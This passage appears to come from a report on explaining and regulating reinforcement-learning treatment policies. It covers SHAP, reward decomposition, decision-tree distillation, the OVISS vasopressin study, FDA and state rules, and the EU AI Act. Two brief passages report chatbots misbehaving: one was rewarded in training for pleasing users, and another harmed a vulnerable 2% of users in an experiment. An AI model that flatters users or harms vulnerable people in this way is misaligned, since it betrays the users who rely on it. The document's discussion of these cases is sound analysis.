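A more promising approach is to give clinicians explanations they can check. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) applies this idea to chest X-rays and argues that trust ratings cannot show whether people go back to the original evidence.

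Doctors can test some reasons for a treatment at the bedside, but they can't check a predicted fall in the risk of death by looking again, as they can with an X-ray. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* said they would want to gather more information themselves, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether the patient would respond to fluid. If a policy could show that it was withholding fluid because it predicted no response, the doctor could test that reason in a few minutes.

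## Explaining a learned policy afterwards, or building one that can be read

The explanations in the sepsis experiments described how the software grouped patients, so doctors could not learn from them why it had chosen a dose. Researchers can explain a finished policy with several other methods, each suited to a different question, or they can train a policy that people can read directly.

Dana's program can illustrate these methods. It still recommends a short message over a full session, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the designers have since added a penalty of 0.5 points for each full session to save therapists' time. The message is now worth 4.6 points and the session 3.3, a difference of 1.3.

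### Which facts about the patient counted

*Feature attribution* assigns each of a program's inputs a share of its output. A widely used version, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a payout among players. SHAP calculates how much the output changes when each fact about the patient is added, and averages that change over every order in which the facts could be added.

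Suppose only two facts about Dana matter: her sleep has improved, and she answered last week's message.

| Facts included | Message's lead over the session |
|---|---|
| None (average patient) | 0.1 |
| Improved sleep | 0.5 |
| Answered last message | 0.7 |
| Both | 1.3 |

Sleep adds 0.4 points if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, which SHAP averages to 0.5. Answering the message adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, which averages to 0.7. Together, the two averages account for the 1.2-point difference between Dana and the average patient.

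The program predicts that the session would help Dana twice as much as the message this week, and it prefers the message only because of the week after. The 1.3 points include that later benefit, but SHAP divides them among facts about Dana today. A therapist who reads "answered last message +0.7, improved sleep +0.5" therefore can't see the timing, and will probably think that the message should help her more this week.

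She can't see the charge for therapist time either. The charge is the same for every patient, so SHAP includes it in the starting figure of 0.1 and assigns none of it to Dana's sleep or her answer. Without the charge, the average patient would get a session.

### What the program expects to gain

*Reward decomposition* shows which parts of the reward favour each treatment. For each action, the program learns a separate value for each part from experience, then chooses the action whose values have the highest sum. The table also splits the symptom reward by week.

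| Part of the value | Message | Session | Message's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, this week | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Symptoms, next week (discounted) | 3.6 | 1.8 | +1.8 |
| Therapist time | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 4.6 | 3.3 | +1.3 |

The therapist can now disagree for a good reason. For example, if Dana has a job interview on Friday, relief this week may matter more to her than the program assumes. But the table doesn't show which facts about Dana led to the estimate of 3.6, or whether that estimate is right.

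A third method compares the outcomes predicted for each treatment. With the message, Dana's questionnaire score is predicted to fall from 14 to 13 next week and 9 the week after. With the session, it is predicted to fall to 12 and then 10. Dana could understand this herself, and staff can later compare the forecast for the treatment she got with what happened, though the forecast for the other treatment remains untested. One patient's result is weak evidence, but if 200 patients like Dana improved by only 1 point in the second week, the clinic would have good reason to distrust the recommendation.

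Many programs also don't make such forecasts. Q-learning stores only values, so developers have to train a separate model to predict questionnaire scores. If that model's predictions disagree with the values that determined the recommendation, the explanation isn't faithful.

### Copying the policy into a decision tree

Developers can show how the program treats patients in general by copying it into a decision tree, a process often called distillation. They run the program on many patients, record its recommendations and train a tree to reproduce them. Saulières counts 34 works that copy an opaque policy into a readable form, most often a tree, and 54 that learn a readable policy directly.

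Suppose the developers run Dana's program on 1,000 past patients and get a tree that sends a message if the score is below 15 and the patient answered the last message, and otherwise books a session. The tree agrees with the program on 970 patients. But 20 of the 1,000 had recently stopped taking antidepressants. The program recommends a session for all 20, while the tree sends messages to 15 of them, so the two agree on 25% of this group, compared with 97% of all patients.

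Adding a branch for these patients would raise overall agreement by only 1.5 percentage points, so a limit on the tree's size could easily rule it out. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the program sent messages to patients who had just stopped their medication, while the tree gave them sessions, a hospital that reviewed only the tree would approve a program it would otherwise have rejected.

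Developers can reduce this risk by reporting agreement separately for high-risk groups. The hospital could also use the tree itself to treat patients. The tree would then be a faithful account of the decisions, but the developers would have to run a new evaluation because the program's results would no longer apply.

### Finding the past patients behind an estimate

None of these methods shows whether the estimates rest on good data. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for the past records on which an evaluation most depends. They define the influence of a record as the change in the estimated value when that record is removed:

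influence = (estimate without the record) − (estimate with it)

Suppose the estimate that a message yields 4 points in Dana's second week comes from five similar patients, who gained 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 points. Without the fifth patient, the average is 2, so the value of the message falls from 4.6 to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. That is below the session's 3.3, and the recommendation changes. A therapist who looked up the fifth patient might find that she had started an antidepressant that week, or that somebody had mistyped her score.

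Gottesman and colleagues propose showing such records to experts and asking whether they are representative. If the experts reject one, the researchers can remove it and recalculate, limit their claims to patients whose evaluation doesn't depend on it, or declare the evaluation unreliable. No expert is needed when an influential record leads to a state where no similar patient received the treatment the policy would choose next, because the data then can't support an evaluation of the policy.

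The researchers tried the method on a cancer simulator and, with practising clinicians, on intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. They warn that an evaluation without influential records can still be wrong. For example, confounding can make every record slightly misleading, but removing any one would hardly change the estimate.

### Lists and trees that people can read

A short list is perhaps the easiest policy to read. Dana's therapist would start at the top and stop at the first line that applies:

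1. If the patient reports thoughts of suicide, book a session.
2. If the score is below 15 and the patient answered the last message, send a message.
3. Otherwise, book a session.

A program can learn such a list by comparing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest estimated value. Length matters as much as format, since nobody could keep the 750 rows of the AI Clinician's table in mind.

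Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, grow decision trees that describe how doctors make decisions. Training starts with a single branch and keeps adding branches as long as they improve predictions on patients set aside for checking. Each branch is a matter of probability:

P(go right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the patient's data, w is the weights on each measurement, and b is a constant. The tree also passes a summary of the patient's history from one visit to the next, so a doctor's response to today's test result can depend on last month's result.

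The researchers can print a simple tree by keeping only the largest weight at each branch, but the printed tree is then an approximation of the trained one. If a branch gave sleep a weight of 0.6 and the questionnaire score a weight of 0.5, the reader would see only sleep. A penalty during training that pushes small weights towards zero makes the approximation closer.

Pace and colleagues tested POETREE on 1,000 simulated patients, on decisions to order brain scans for 1,625 people in an Alzheimer's study, and on antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive-care patients. They also asked clinicians to rate how well they could understand the models, but only five took part, all British, which is too small a group for firm conclusions. Because POETREE is trained without a reward, a version trained on data from Dana's clinic would show when therapists send messages, but not whether the messages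 help.

### Recommending what most clinicians do

Imitating doctors' choices, known as behaviour cloning, can also produce treatment advice. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) train a decision tree to predict which treatment doctors will choose. Each end point of the tree is a group of patients whom doctors treated in similar ways, and the simplest version of the policy recommends that group's most common treatment.

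Suppose Dana's group includes 100 past patients, of whom 60 got a session, 30 got a message and 10 got a medication review. The simplest policy recommends a session, the most common treatment. A second version keeps the two most common treatments, weights them two to one, and lets the therapist choose. A third recommends whichever of those two had the better average outcome, which might be the message.

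Matsson and colleagues applied the method to 1,565 American patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. Arthritis patients often stay on the same drug for years, so a single tree would mostly learn to predict "no change". They therefore used separate trees to predict the first treatment, whether the doctor changes it, and what the doctor changes it to. If the second tree gives a 10% chance of a change and the third gives a 40% chance that a change is to drug B, the chance of a switch to B is 4%.

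They split the patients into training and test sets in 50 different ways and estimated each policy's value by weighted importance sampling. The table shows averages over the 50 splits. The arthritis reward is 10 minus the patient's next disease-activity score, so a gain of 1 point means a disease score 1 point lower. The sepsis reward is the same as the AI Clinician's.

| Policy | Arthritis value | Arthritis effective sample | Sepsis value | Sepsis effective sample |
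|---|---|---|---|---|
| What doctors did | −1.1 | 779.0 | 71.6 | 2,297.0 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406.1 | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17.1 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 | 7.3 | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The bottom row shows why the effective sample size matters. Treating sepsis patients at random gets the highest value in the column, but that estimate is based on an effective sample of fewer than two patients. Deep Q-learning's 89.3 is no better supported. These estimates are too poorly supported to show whether the reinforcement-learning policies are better or worse than the readable ones.

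The result for the most common arthritis treatment is much more solid. It suggests that disease activity would be 1.8 points lower per visit if every doctor did what most of them already do. The middle half of the 50 estimates runs from 0.4 to 0.8, well above the −1.2 to −1.0 for what doctors did. For sepsis, the same range is 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the doctors' 71.6, so that advantage is uncertain. The splits reuse the same patients, so these ranges understate how much the results might vary elsewhere.

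Confounding could explain even the arthritis gain, if doctors depart from the usual treatment mainly for patients who worry them for some unrecorded reason. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded factors may have affected their estimates and consider the problem most serious for the version that uses outcomes.

A readable tree does help people look for such factors. An arthritis specialist can go through it branch by branch and ask what else her colleagues would have considered. The approach can't discover a treatment that few doctors have tried, but Matsson and colleagues accept this because they see little practical value in a policy nobody can evaluate.

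### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA* by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), took the opposite approach, using an opaque policy and adding an explanation afterwards. Patients in septic shock usually get norepinephrine first to raise their blood pressure. The policy was trained on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to decide when to add a second drug, vasopressin. Every hour for up to 120 hours, it chose whether to start vasopressin.

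The researchers then compared its recommendations with what doctors did for 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

| | Doctors | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours after the onset of shock (median) | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute, median) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ-failure score, 0 to 24 (median) | 9 | 7 |
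| Blood lactate (mmol per litre, median) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Kalimouttou and colleagues used SHAP to explain the policy. The four most important inputs were the time since shock began, the organ-failure score, the norepinephrine dose and the lactate level. These are sensible inputs, but a doctor can't treat a patient from the ranking because it doesn't give the levels at which to start the drug. The medians in the table are more informative, but they aren't a rule either.

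The estimated reward was 31 points higher under the policy than under the doctors' decisions (95% interval 15 to 52). After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). That adjustment makes the result stronger evidence than the AI Clinician's graph of mortality against dose differences.

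Patients whose treatment matched a learned policy may still simply have received better care in general, a possibility that *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* raises about its own reinforcement-learning policy. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could fully explain their result if it was linked to both agreement and mortality by a ratio of at least 1.46. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would be enough to remove the result's statistical significance. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the data lacked several important factors, including which antibiotics patients got and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection.

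The result also depended on the designers' settings. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer significant. The result also lost significance with two-hour steps, and when every part of the reward had equal weight. An explanation based on the top four inputs would leave out all of these choices.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by an intensive-care clinician, adds the concern that the training method could favour starting vasopressin in situations where no doctor in the data had done so, and that nothing in the training penalised this. The reviewer still supports testing this kind of policy on patients, with a person checking its decisions.

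Murray and colleagues also consider the benefit surprisingly large. In pooled randomised trials, drugs of this type reduced the risk of death by about 5%, with an uncertainty interval that included no effect. Better timing might explain the difference, since the trials did not tailor timing to each patient. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care director Natalie Achamallah says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

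Veeva's *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* describes a randomised trial of 300 patients, in which a computer prompts doctors to start vasopressin at either a lower or a higher dose of norepinephrine. The trial should help show whether starting earlier is better, but it won't test the OVISS policy, which also considers lactate, organ failure and time. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS researchers plan to introduce their model in hospitals and later expand nationally.

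### Whether readability costs performance

Defenders of opaque policies often argue that a rule simple enough to read will treat patients less well. OVISS seems to support this argument. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the policy with three simple rules: start vasopressin when lactate is above 4, when the norepinephrine dose is above 0.7, or when blood pressure is still low 12 hours after shock began. All three were associated with more deaths than the doctors' own decisions.

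But Murray and colleagues object that these rules start the drug too late to be clinically relevant. They suggest starting it at a lactate above 2, a norepinephrine dose above 0.25, or six hours after onset. Those thresholds are close to the medians at which the OVISS policy started vasopressin (2.5, 0.20 and four hours), so a one-line rule might achieve much of the policy's benefit. However, as a check on their method, the OVISS researchers tested a rule that started vasopressin in every patient after two hours, and it showed no benefit (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). Starting early may therefore not be enough, but this result doesn't rule out a short rule that also considers lactate and dose.

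The evidence is clearer on how well readable models predict what doctors do. Pace and colleagues note that such models often match doctors' actions less closely, although they report that POETREE did better than leading alternatives. Matsson and colleagues compared their trees with a neural network, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For arthritis, the best trees scored 94.9 and the network 91.8. For sepsis, the network scored slightly higher, at 88.1 to 86.9. The arthritis trees probably did well because the researchers built in knowledge of how doctors change drugs.

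On these data, readable policies therefore imitate doctors as well as opaque ones do, or nearly as well. Nobody knows whether they lead to worse health for patients, because the estimates for opaque policies are too unreliable to compare. A fairer test would train a short tree on the OVISS data, with the same reward, and evaluate it on the same patients as the opaque policy. Until somebody does this, a hospital has no good reason to assume that a readable policy would save fewer lives.

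A readable rule can still be a bad one. According to The Bottom Line, the OVISS reward gives a patient 1 point for each hour of survival and subtracts 20 for death, alongside smaller rewards for improving measurements. Leaving those smaller rewards aside, a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours scores 24, and so does one who dies after 44 hours. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the patient who dies scores slightly more, 22.8 against 21.4. If the researchers turned their policy into three plain lines about lactate, dose and time, a doctor could easily read the whole rule but couldn't tell from it that the policy had been scored this way.

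## Laws that require a clinician to review the recommendation

In the United States, developers can sometimes sell decision-support software without medical-device review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if clinicians can check the recommendations themselves. Several states go further and require a therapist to approve the software's recommendations. European law imposes duties on developers and gives patients some rights.

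### The American test for decision-support software

In 2016, Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Under the U.S. Code, decision-support software is excluded if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. Its developer must also intend it to enable the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

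This test concerns the software's purpose and doesn't require a clinician to review anything. Software that fails the test isn't banned, but it counts as a device, so the developer may have to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. A hospital could lawfully use a completely opaque policy that the FDA had authorised based on a good trial. The FDA can also bring excluded software back under the device rules, after at least 30 days of public comment, if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely.

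FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets the test. For software to meet the criterion on independent review, the agency recommends that developers state in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply however complex or proprietary the software is.

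In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to be less strict about software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Such software still fails the criterion on supporting decisions, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The guidance gives examples of this exception but no general test for when only one option is appropriate.

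The revision also removed urgency as a consideration under the criterion on supporting decisions but kept it under the one on independent review, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse when a clinician has no time to consider other information. The change may make little practical difference, since many healthcare decisions could qualify as time-critical, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

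### Applying the test to the Monday list and a deep policy

The FDA has not published a ruling on the pain programme's weekly list, and research trials have their own rules. If a company sold the same system to ordinary clinics, the test might apply as follows.

The inputs would probably be acceptable. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include one that uses the average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options.

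Recommending a single type of session is harder to defend. The exception for cases with only one appropriate option hardly suits a system built on the idea that a patient might do well with any of three. The company could point to another FDA example, in which software assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative care or referral to a surgeon, but there a clinician reviews the recommendation before acting on it. If the company kept the trial's rule that therapists must stay within 15% of the assigned session length, the software would be directing their judgement.

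The list would also fail the independent review requirement if it came without reasons, and the protocol suggests it did. In the lung-disease example, the software shows how many days of step data are missing and compares the patient with similar people. The company could similarly list all three sessions with their predictions and uncertainty bonuses, and mark missing answers.

A company might instead call the list a scheduling tool, because the statute also excludes administrative software such as appointment schedules. That argument looks weak, since the list sets how much treatment a patient gets based on his symptoms.

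Suppose that a neural network runs Dana's program. The FDA accepts AI as a method and doesn't ask developers to disclose a network's weights, so opacity alone would not disqualify the program. But two of the agency's examples suggest that a general description would not be enough. In the first, developers trained software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram on 100,000 cases and disclosed its overall performance. It still fails because its inputs are unclear, details of the data are missing, and the clinician can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation. The second, a ranked list of depression treatments, fails because the clinician can't read the full studies behind it or see which ones best match her patient.

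Dana's developers could fix the first set of faults by naming the inputs, describing the data and listing the most important factors. The second set would be harder to fix if the network had learned from clinic records, because there would be no published studies to match to Dana. The FDA's recommendations also don't mention rewards or discount factors. A careful developer might disclose them as part of the "logic or methods relied upon", but one who left them out could still follow much of the guidance without telling the therapist that the program's reward includes a penalty for using her time.

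The AI Clinician and OVISS would almost certainly count as medical devices, however well their developers explained them. The FDA's position is that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the requirement that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also treats hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, which is a kind of input that non-device software can't use.

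### Chatbots and software that keeps changing

Therapy chatbots can't use this exclusion, because they advise patients directly. On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed medical devices that use generative AI for mental health. By then, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition.

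Chatbot companies may be able to use another exclusion in the statute, which covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told the committee that Ash supports people with stress and relationship problems, and he urged it to affirm that such wellness products can remain low-risk. He said the app repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they must combine it with professional care, although the company had launched it as an AI "designed for therapy". Diana Zuckerman, president of the research organisation NCHR, objected that wellness can't be reliably separated from treatment because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

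The committee also heard about software that changes after authorisation. Under the FDA's system of predetermined change control plans, a developer describes the changes it plans to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

This suits a model that its developers retrain and test twice a year. It is less clear how it would work for an app like HeartSteps, which could produce thousands of policies in one study. The plan would have to cover the nightly updating procedure and its limits, such as keeping the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%, rather than each new policy.

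Zuckerman said evaluating constantly changing systems is nearly impossible, especially for an agency with limited resources. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine possible changes in behaviour before authorising a product instead of leaving them to later monitoring. Two speakers from MIT proposed that companies provide an interface for independent researchers to test the current version with simulated patients in crisis. This proposal seems the most useful for a chatbot like Ruth's, especially if researchers could also change a simulated user's stored ratings.

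The FDA had not issued definitive guidance on generative AI by July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026). In March, the White House published a framework that favours light regulation and urges Congress to override many state AI laws. The American Medical Association has asked Congress for stricter rules. TechTarget's *AMA urges greater oversight of AI mental health chatbots* reports that the association wants continuous safety monitoring of healthcare chatbots and a ban on chatbots diagnosing or treating mental health conditions.

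### State laws on AI in psychotherapy

Illinois passed one of the strictest state laws in 2025. It bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. They may use AI to generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans only if they review and approve them. They may not use AI to "detect emotions or mental states", and reviewing and approving the output does not lift this ban, according to a comparison of state laws in the National Law Review.

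Dana's therapist could therefore use the program in Illinois if she approved each recommendation. But the topic recommender might be unlawful even if Tom's therapist reviewed every suggestion and score, because its running estimate of his bond with her could count as detecting a mental state.

| State | Chatbots offering therapy | Therapists' use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | Recommendations and plans need review and approval |
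| Maine | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | Recommendations and plans need review and approval |
| Colorado | Companies may offer chatbots but not present them as therapists, and health plans may not pay for AI therapy from 2027 | Recommendations and plans need review and approval |
| Rhode Island | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | AI may not determine recommendations or plans, with limited exceptions |
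| Nevada | Companies may not offer them | Generally administrative tasks only |
| Utah | Companies may offer them if the chatbot discloses that it is AI | No comparable limit described |

The entries come from the National Law Review's comparison, and the last one means only that the comparison doesn't mention a limit for Utah. So the same chatbot could be lawful in Utah and unlawful in Nevada. Ruth learns from Utah's disclosure that she is talking to a machine, but not that it was rewarded in training for pleasing users.

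California's legislature passed a bill, SB 903, with a rule like those in Colorado and Maine, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The bill would have allowed AI to make therapeutic decisions only with a licensed professional's "review and approval" and banned companies from offering psychotherapy through chatbots. Newsom objected that it would limit clinicians' use of tools, in part by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval", and invited a narrower bill. SB 903's sponsor, Senator Padilla, plans to try again. Another bill, AB 1979, became law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. With limited exceptions, it prohibits health facilities from using AI to independently perform a licensed professional's functions.

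Newsom's objection has some merit, because constant approval takes time and can become a formality. A therapist who had three hours to approve a Monday list of 40 patients would have four and a half minutes for each, if she did nothing else. But without an approval requirement, the law would allow the list to take effect without a therapist seeing it. A narrower bill might exempt routine screening and require approval only for treatment decisions, though a program that rations therapist time does some screening and makes some treatment decisions.

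### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Software that recommends treatment usually qualifies, because EU law on medical devices requires an outside body to assess it. Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also provide instructions that cover matters including accuracy and known risks. The article doesn't specify a method of explanation, so it doesn't require a readable policy.

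Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The pain trial's 15% rule would be hard to reconcile with this in ordinary care, because a therapist told to keep to the assigned length can't really override the system.

Neither article applies to these systems yet. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but a 2026 amendment known as the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

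Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But it covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage and decisions by public authorities about eligibility for healthcare. It does not cover a treatment recommender that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. In that case, Dana would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even if her therapist had received plenty of information under Article 13.

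She might do better under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, an Austrian customer had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

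An explanation limited to Dana's personal data could leave out the charge for therapist time, which is the same for every patient. She would have a good argument that the charge is one of the "principles" the Court had in mind.

The right to an explanation also applies only if the decision is fully automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect. If Dana's therapist genuinely reviews the recommendation, Dana probably loses the right. If the therapist merely approves whatever the system recommends, Dana may keep it, because the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily.

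### What a reviewer could still miss

| Rule | Information about the system | Power to override | Explanation to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA test for decision support | For the clinician | Assumed | No |
| Illinois approval rule | Not specified | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | For the hospital or clinic | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Enough to oversee the system | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | Yes, for listed uses |
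| GDPR, as applied in C-203/22 | No | The patient can contest the decision | Yes, for automated decisions |

None of these rules guarantees that a reviewer can detect an error. Doctors in the simulated ward were free to reject dangerous advice but would not have stopped all of it.

The FDA's guidance would make some errors easier to catch. If Ray types an extra zero in his step count, software that follows the guidance should flag the unexpected value, and his therapist can ask him about it. In Illinois, she would have to approve the recommendation but might never see the step count.

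Complying with every rule would make little difference to other errors. Even if the developers of a sepsis policy disclosed every input and left the doctor free to override the dose, she could still follow advice distorted by something nobody had recorded, such as mottled skin.

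## What an explanation would have to show before clinical use

The laws leave developers much freedom in choosing what to explain, and researchers disagree about whether anyone should have to explain a medical recommendation at all. Most of their arguments concern software that predicts or diagnoses. Some arguments on both sides apply less well to a policy like Dana's, which acts every week, affects the patient's condition at the next decision, and may itself change between decisions.

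### Whether to require an explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. She points out that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it could replace the model. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its users don't know where. She thinks that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

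Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as ages and test results. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, but three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Her team gained more by interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions.

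Repeated decisions strengthen her argument about imperfect explanations. If a decision tree built to copy Dana's program matches it on 90% of decisions, and the mismatches are independent, the chance that it matches throughout a ten-week course is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An early mismatch also affects later weeks, because a different treatment in week two would probably leave Dana in a different state in week three.

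Rudin's argument for readable models is weaker when a policy keeps learning. A therapist can memorise a three-line list, but if the system rewrote it every night, as HeartSteps did with its rules, she would have to relearn it every morning. Rudin's evidence also comes from prediction, where researchers can count correct answers. Her condition that the data be meaningful fits Dana's questionnaire scores much better than Ruth's conversations.

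Opponents of a general requirement for explanations cite examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. A doctor who relied on explanations would have rejected both drugs and accepted the operation. These opponents argue that regulators should ask for proof that a system works at a specific task, without also requiring an explanation of how it works.

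This is persuasive for a fixed policy that has done well in a randomised trial. But not knowing how a treatment works is different from not knowing why a particular patient is getting it. A psychiatrist can't fully explain how lithium works, but she can explain that she prescribed it because the patient has had two manic episodes and has healthy kidneys, and a colleague can disagree. An opaque policy lacks this kind of explanation. Doctors' judgements about individuals are often hard to inspect too, but a colleague can at least question the doctor and compare her answers with the patient's notes.

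Lithium also stays the same after the trial, while a policy that keeps learning changes. Recruiting patients for REACT took nearly three years, so nobody could repeat such a trial after every update. Researchers can instead test the whole learning procedure, as they did in REACT, but the result is an average over many versions of the policy and may not hold for later versions.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object to relying on today's explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that small changes to the input can alter an explanation and that different methods can give contradictory explanations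 of the same prediction.

Validating a treatment policy is much harder than validating a program that reads scans. A test on other hospitals' records can repeat the bias of the original estimate, as with the AI Clinician, so adequate validation would have to include prospective tests.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to the critics that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding of a system, make clinicians who use it more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. The first claim is plausible. A therapist who knows that messages mostly go to patients who answered last week can anticipate many recommendations, even if the program's calculation is more complicated. The experiments in which clinicians chose treatments have so far provided little support for the claim about accuracy.

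Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque program if it is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Evidence of its reliability would include checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether its results depend on artefacts of the model, its history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They doubt that an added explanation can establish trust on its own, because the program that generates the explanation may be just as opaque. They are less consistent about transparency, arguing that trust doesn't require it but later calling it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

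Their standard is strict enough to rule out the sepsis policies that Gottesman and colleagues built, because those policies' recommendations depended heavily on the random starting point for the clustering. But "most of the time" is a weak guarantee when a policy treats some people differently from others. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that harmed a vulnerable 2% of users would still have had an excellent overall record.

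Durán and Jongsma add that a trustworthy result isn't enough to justify acting on it. If a program correctly finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another, equally concerned with safety, waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The program should therefore rank suitable treatments and present their risks, so that patients can choose according to their own values. Training a policy on a fixed reward settles part of that choice in advance. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, the first being that believing a result doesn't by itself justify acting on it.

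The arguments support requiring specific information more than requiring explainability in general. A hospital could reasonably use a fixed policy that nobody can interpret if a good trial showed that patients did better on it. Explanations matter most for questions the trial leaves open: whether the policy's goal suits the patient being treated, whether the patient differs from the people in the trial, and whether the policy has changed since the trial.

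### What patients need to understand

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Agony of Opacity* that people who turn to chatbots in severe distress need a higher standard of interpretability than people who use them for other purposes. They cite research suggesting that distress makes it harder to reflect on new information and easier to accept it as fact, especially when it seems to come from an authority. In one of the interview studies they cite, a user described ChatGPT's advice as "pure science".

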